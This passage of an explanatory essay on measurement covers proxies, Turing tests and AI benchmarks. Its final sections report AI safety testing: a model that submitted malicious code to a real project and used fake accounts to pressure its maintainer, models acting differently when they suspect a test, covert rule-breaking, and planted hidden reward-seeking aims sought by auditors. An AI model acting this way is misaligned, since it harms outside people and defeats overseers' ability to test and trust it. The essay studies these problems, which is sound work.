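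Online companies have tested the idea more often, over shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared decisions based on an index with decisions based on two months of results in 200 Netflix experiments, and the two agreed about 95% of the time. Of the changes the index favoured, 79% were also justified by the two-month results, and the index identified 65% of all the changes those results justified. These figures imply that the two-month results justified only about one change in ten, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with them about 90% of the time. The 79% and 65% are therefore more informative than the 95%.

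Sigerson and colleagues found that using the early value of the late outcome is often hard to beat. The workshop's participants mostly judged a measure by whether it led to the same decision, so this finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the GAIN result. The naive estimate for GAIN overstated the benefit, but it would have passed that test because it had the right sign throughout.

The participants also agreed that effects rarely change sign over time, with some exceptions in which a company that relied on the first month would have made the wrong decision. When Facebook removed several quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of one group of users, activity in that group was higher after a month by most measures but lower after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and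 then rose above that of the comparison group.

Many participants doubted the assumptions behind indices built from ordinary user data. People with more free time use a service more this month and are also more likely to be using it next year, so the data exaggerate how much increasing this month's use would increase next year's. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such a hidden common cause can even produce the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases with such unobserved causes. Sigerson and colleagues think nothing can replace a good long-term experiment for building or checking an index.

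### When a better measure is worth its price

The factory worker could decide whether to scan an egg by comparing the cost of the scan with the cost of the mistakes it would prevent. *The Value of Information in War* credits the general theory to Ronald Howard of Stanford, who developed it in 1966, and illustrates it with an umbrella. There is a 10% chance of rain that would ruin a $500 suit, so going without an umbrella costs $50 on average, and a $20 umbrella is worth buying. Someone with a perfect forecast would buy the umbrella only on the one day in ten when it rains, at an average cost of $2. The forecast is therefore worth up to $18.

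The value of perfect information is the most any measurement can be worth, so it gives a quick way to rule out measurements that cost more. Suppose that keeping the science course gains the district $1,000 for every point the true pass rate is above the cut-off, and loses $1,000 for every point it is below. If the estimate is 50%, give or take 6 points, and the cut-off is 60%, the district will drop the course and is almost certainly right to do so, which means that knowing the exact pass rate would be worth less than a dollar.

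If the cut-off were 48%, the district would keep the course, with about a 27% chance of being wrong. If it was wrong, the error would average 1.9 points. Perfect information would be worth 0.27 × $1,900, or just over $500. Another 200 expert checks at $5 each would cost $1,000, so they wouldn't be worth buying even at this cut-off.

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant, popularised these calculations in the book *How to Measure Anything* and argues that organisations tend to measure the wrong things. A summary by Itana (2019) describes 20 large IT investments that Hubbard's practice analysed, each with 40 to 80 uncertain quantities. Most of the quantities had an information value of zero, and clients had routinely not measured those with a high value. An article in *Analytics* (2014) reports the same pattern in more than 80 analyses. These were all decisions by clients of one consultancy, so the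 pattern may be weaker elsewhere. A plausible cause is that people measure what they already know how to measure, whether or not the result could change what they do.

Even a small sample can be useful when you know very little. If you pick five members of any population at random, there is a 93.75% chance that the population's median lies between the smallest and largest of the five. The median falls outside that range only if all five are above the median or all five are below it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%.

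A measurement can leave people less certain. *how to measure anything*, a discussion on LessWrong, gives the case of someone who is 90% sure that a coin landed heads, then sees evidence that favours tails by nine to one and becomes only 50% sure. The evidence was still worth having if they were about to bet heavily on heads.

### When there is no reference measure

Without experts, the district would have only the grader's marks. It might suspect that the grader favours long answers and try to estimate that bias from the marks themselves. Xu and colleagues show why this fails when a grader compares answers in pairs. Suppose its choices depend on

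apparent quality = true quality + c × length

where length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. If long answers come out 2 units ahead on average, they may be no better and c may be 2. Or they may be 2 units better and c may be 0. Or they may be a unit worse and c may be 3. All three possibilities predict exactly the same choices, so collecting more choices can't separate them. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real comparisons, where even 26 times as much data added no information about c.

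Statistical programs produce a score "corrected" for length by assuming that length and quality are unrelated. The correction helps when that is roughly true, but when good answers tend to be longer, it removes some of the real difference in quality along with the bias.

Two kinds of extra information can help. With ten or more answers that had trusted quality ratings, Xu and colleagues could test whether a correction made the grader more accurate, and in 6,000 simulated decisions they never adopted a harmful correction. The district can also write the same content in a long and a short version. Both versions are equal in quality by design, so any difference in their marks is due to length. This second method detects only a bias that someone thought to test for.

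A reference measure may also be less accurate than what it is supposed to check. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. One candidate gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and a second gets those 85 right plus another 5. Marked against the judge's answers, the first candidate scores 95 and the second scores 90, because each question that a candidate gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as an error. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when the candidates are right wherever the judge is right.

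For properties such as anxiety or understanding, every reference is itself a proxy. The other steps can still expose a bad measure, for instance if it fails on cases with known answers or disagrees with measures that have different weaknesses. But a measure that passes them all may share an error with everything it was compared with. If the district's experts are also impressed by confident prose, 50% is a good estimate of how many explanations experts would accept, but it overestimates how many pupils understand the seasons. The 6-point margin doesn't cover that error, because it reflects only the chance involved in which 200 explanations the experts read.

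## What tests of AI systems measure

People who question a chatbot can mistake confident prose for understanding, as experts can when they read pupils' explanations. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a way round this problem. He began with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define "think". Relying on how people use the word would mean settling the question by opinion poll, which he called absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

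In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

Unlike people who fall into attribute substitution, Turing swapped the questions openly, so his readers can judge how much the game reveals about thinking.

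### A machine that passes

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the AI as the person half the time. The table gives the results of 1,023 games.

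| AI system | How often the interrogator took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told only to seem human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, told only to seem human | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told only to seem human | 21% |

ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators could spot a machine, yet they chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in nearly three out of four games. Longer conversations reduced the advantage, but the newer GPT-5 still won 59% of 15-minute games.

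These results show whether people can tell such a system from a stranger in a short chat, which someone worried about online fraud needs to know. The results are much weaker evidence about thinking, partly because the interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

The character that worked so well was a shy young person who used slang and knew about internet culture. Some of the interrogators' most accurate verdicts came from judging a participant human for not knowing something that any AI should know. A model can therefore do better in this game by hiding its abilities. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

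Bergen also suggested that the models could seem human but were less able to work out how to do so, since they needed a researcher to write the character. That may be out of date. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions and then play in Finnish. They expected it to fail, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the person correctly, 16 mistook the machine for the person and 3 were undecided.

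Segersven and Henttonen counted this as a pass because the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. By that rule, a small study is easier to pass than a large one. With only 33 decided verdicts, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so judges who were right two-thirds of the time in the long run could have produced this result. But judges who went by language were wrong more often than right, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. The result therefore depends on what the judges know about AI as well as on the model.

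*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's description more closely. It set no time limit and included the original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. GPT-4-Turbo failed badly by Turing's comparison, since interrogators identified the players correctly in 36 of 37 games against it, compared with 16 of 37 of the original games.

Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims that AI has passed the Turing test are premature. However, they tested GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than the systems that passed, and they instructed it to write formally. To find out whether the time limit matters, someone would have to test a newer model with a better persona and let the interrogator question it for as long as they wanted.

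### Why people ask "is it AGI?"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do all or most of the intellectual work that people can. Temtsin and colleagues hope Turing's game can help decide whether a system qualifies. But people who ask "is it AGI?" want to know different things, and the game would help few of them.

According to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026), Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. He uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A month later his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%. The two could agree about what every future system will be able to do and still give different dates for "AGI", because they define it differently.

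The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts a more specific event, the arrival of AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. It says this will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. People will still have to agree on what counts as replacing a researcher, but they can look for evidence of it in a laboratory.

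Lawyers may ask whether a system is AGI because a contract contains the word. Temtsin and colleagues mention a dispute over its meaning in the $13 billion deal between Microsoft and OpenAI. Chalmers pointed out that the parties to a contract can't settle such a dispute by avoiding the word. The Information reported in December 2024 that an earlier agreement had tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. An accountant can check a profit figure, but a company might earn that much from a system with narrow abilities, or lose money on one with very broad abilities. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Some of the companies' obligations to each other would depend on the panel's answer.

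Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be strong evidence of originality, because the theory couldn't be in the training material. But almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed the same test, so a system's failure would be little evidence that it lacked originality. The test would also be hard to run, since far less text survives from before 1911 than modern systems learn from, and a later editor's footnote could reveal the theory.

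A firm that wants to know whether an AI system can do its accounts would learn little from any of these tests. It would learn more by giving the system last year's records and comparing the results with the accounts it already trusts.

### Inside 445 benchmarks

Most claims about what AI systems can do rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well benchmarks support the claims based on them. The review started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model removed those that were clearly off the subject. 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

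| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the property it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures that property | 53.4% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even when papers gave definitions, experts in the field disputed 47.8% of them, including those of properties such as "harmlessness".

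The lack of statistics matters most when scores are close. Suppose one model gets 80% on a benchmark of 200 questions and another gets 84%. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the margin of error on the 4-point difference is

1.96 × √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 200) ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 points, so the second model may be no better than the first.

Bean and colleagues recommend that people who build a benchmark should:

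1. define the property;
2. measure that property and nothing else;
3. choose tasks that represent it fairly;
4. explain the limits of any material they reuse;
5. check whether models have already seen the questions;
6. report uncertainty;
7. study the mistakes models make;
8. justify the claim that the score measures the property.

AIME, an American school mathematics contest, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on old AIME papers may not show how well it handles awkward numbers. Another benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school arithmetic problems in words. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a test of solving such problems, but less clearly valid as a measure of logical reasoning. Models have also scored markedly lower on new problems of the same kind, probably because they had seen some of the originals in training.

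When two of the review's experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately well. The review also leaves out benchmarks, some of them influential, that companies released without presenting them at a conference.

### One ability or several?

A mathematics benchmark may also test reading, as a pupil's mathematics exam does. Factor analysis can help separate the two skills by looking for a few hidden quantities that would explain why many scores rise and fall together. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied it to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles. The puzzles ranged from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them.

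Models that did well on one set usually did well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. A standard analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the scores had in common. Earlier researchers had called such a factor general ability. Kearns argues that it is largely a proxy for size, meaning the number of parameters in the model, and proposes an alternative in which size helps to explain several distinct abilities:

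ability = w × log(size) + other influences

score = loading × ability + error

Here w is how strongly size affects an ability, and the loading is how strongly the ability affects a score. Kearns also replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because no model can score above 100% and even one that guesses gets some answers right. With these changes, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

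It is less clear that size explains the change. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have split the dominant factor. Size also accounted for only 47% of the variation in that factor. Larger models may also be more able in general, so a factor that follows size could still measure a real ability.

Kearns then tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on puzzles left out of the analysis. For the models that did best on those puzzles, the average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method that also combined scores. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 sets. Predictions based on size alone had a much larger error of 3.56. A model's results on other puzzles therefore seem to help predict how it will do on a new one, beyond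 what we could guess from its size.

### One model, two scores

A model's test score also depends on the setup, though people often report it as if it belonged to the model alone. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its Turing test games with one set of instructions and 36% with another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes these results from ARC Prize, the test's organiser, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

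With the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, nearly nine points higher than Astra. Astra's 100% came from a different setup, so comparing it with Fable's 79% would misleadingly put Astra well ahead.

Both of Astra's scores are useful. People worried about what a model might make possible should look at the best result anyone has obtained with it, but those choosing between two models should compare them under the same conditions, preferably the conditions in which they will use the model at work.

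The scores still have some value despite these difficulties. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. Scores with the standard setup rose to 70.3% in eight months, which is far too large an increase to be sampling error. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, which would inflate the score as a measure of general reasoning. But the progress would be an illusion only if the same models did badly on unfamiliar tasks, and Kearns's correlations suggest that models that score well on one task usually score well on others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also reported in November 2026 that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score automatically.

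A benchmark can show large changes over time and still be a poor guide to how two close competitors differ or whether anyone can use the work a system produces.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

Programmers write automatic tests to check that code does its job, so coding is easy to turn into a benchmark. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), METR gave 18 real tasks from open-source software projects to an AI agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed a sample of the work by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted without changes.

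The code often did the main job but lacked documentation, had too few tests of its own or was hard to maintain. METR estimated that a person would need another 20 to 30 minutes to fix work that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task would take. The agent could still save time, but the 38% pass rate measured how often its code worked, while the project's maintainers wanted to know whether they could add the code to their project.

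Newer agents can do much more, and the gap now appears in harder work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both sets of results. Two projects are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can run every experiment successfully without producing research that experts in the subject find convincing.

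### What a model says it would do

Many safety tests involve asking a model questions, such as whether it would be wrong to attack a particular computer or whether a particular person is real. The answers are a proxy for what the model would do, but an incident in July 2026 showed that the two can differ greatly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could break into computers by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do, including whether criminals could misuse them. The model therefore had real internet access and lacked some of its usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment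 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulations and asked the model directly about the situations it faced. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people.

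The model's answers were evidence that it could recognise harm, which is different from avoiding it. A questionnaire would have measured only recognition, and the model might have scored well. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

The rate of nine runs in 43, about one in five, is for a model with a hacking task, an internet connection and reduced safeguards. We can't infer from it how often the same model would do something similar while answering a company's emails. Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations are useful in a different way, because they let researchers change one thing at a time and see whether the behaviour changes.

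### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because the system may then behave differently, as a driver may slow down on seeing a police car. A factory scanner doesn't have this problem, since an egg contains the same metal whether or not anyone scans it.

People usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects it is being tested, making the results look too good. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence of this. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they reasoned that they were in a test. The researchers changed how much the models reasoned about being tested, so the link was more than a correlation.

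The July incident shows that suspicion can also make behaviour worse. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were part of a simulation. If it believed this, it may have treated a real attack as a game, but it may also have been making an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid reasoning makes a model harder to monitor. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

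Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, and their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

A small calculation shows why the attack rate alone can't settle this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model attacks in 30% of runs when it takes the situation for real and in 5% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, the overall rate is

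0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%

If a newer version suspects a test in 80% of runs, the rate is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

The attack rate has fallen by more than half, but the newer version is just as likely as the old one to attack when it takes the situation to be real.

Testers could compare only the runs in which neither model mentions a test. This would help, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down, and the scenarios that arouse no suspicion may also differ from the rest in other ways. A better experiment would change what the model believes about its situation and leave everything else the same. Højmark and colleagues did something similar when they trained copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about its grader.

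The problem also appears in OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was in a test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model carried out attacks in which it created fake identities to deceive developers, and did so more often than the company's previous models. AISI used other language models to simulate the whole setting, so nobody was at risk, but a simulation gives the model more chances to notice that something is artificial. Connecting the setting to the outside world makes it more realistic, which reduces that problem but creates the danger that AISI ran into in July.

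### Looking for flaws that someone planted

If a model might hide its aims, testers need to know whether their methods could find them. Nobody has a reference measure of a model's true aims to check the results against, but testers can train a model to have a particular hidden aim and see whether people who don't know about it can find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They taught the model about supposed errors in such programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting a high score and not just a list of tricks.

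Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden aim. They searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways and used tools that pick out concepts in its internal activity. The team that failed could only talk to the model. An outside auditor with the same limited access might therefore miss a flaw that the developer could find.

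Human audits of AI models are slow and expensive, so Anthropic built AI agents to do them. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found a model's hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it in 42%.

The main objection is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw by training the model heavily on one subject, which can leave clear traces. The auditors also know there is something to find. A flaw that arises by accident could be vaguer, rarer or spread across many kinds of behaviour, and perhaps nobody has thought of the right question to ask about it.

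*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, planted by different methods. Auditing agents had more success with models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents than with models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour itself. Training the models further not to confess made the behaviour harder to find. If the success rate depends this much on how researchers plant a flaw, a rate measured on planted flaws may not apply to natural ones.

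The difference affects how reassuring a clean result should be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they find 75% of such flaws, as three of the four teams did, then by Bayes' rule a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw to

0.1 × 0.25 / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) ≈ 2.7%

If they find only 25% of natural flaws, the same clean audit leaves the chance at 7.7%, not much below where it started.
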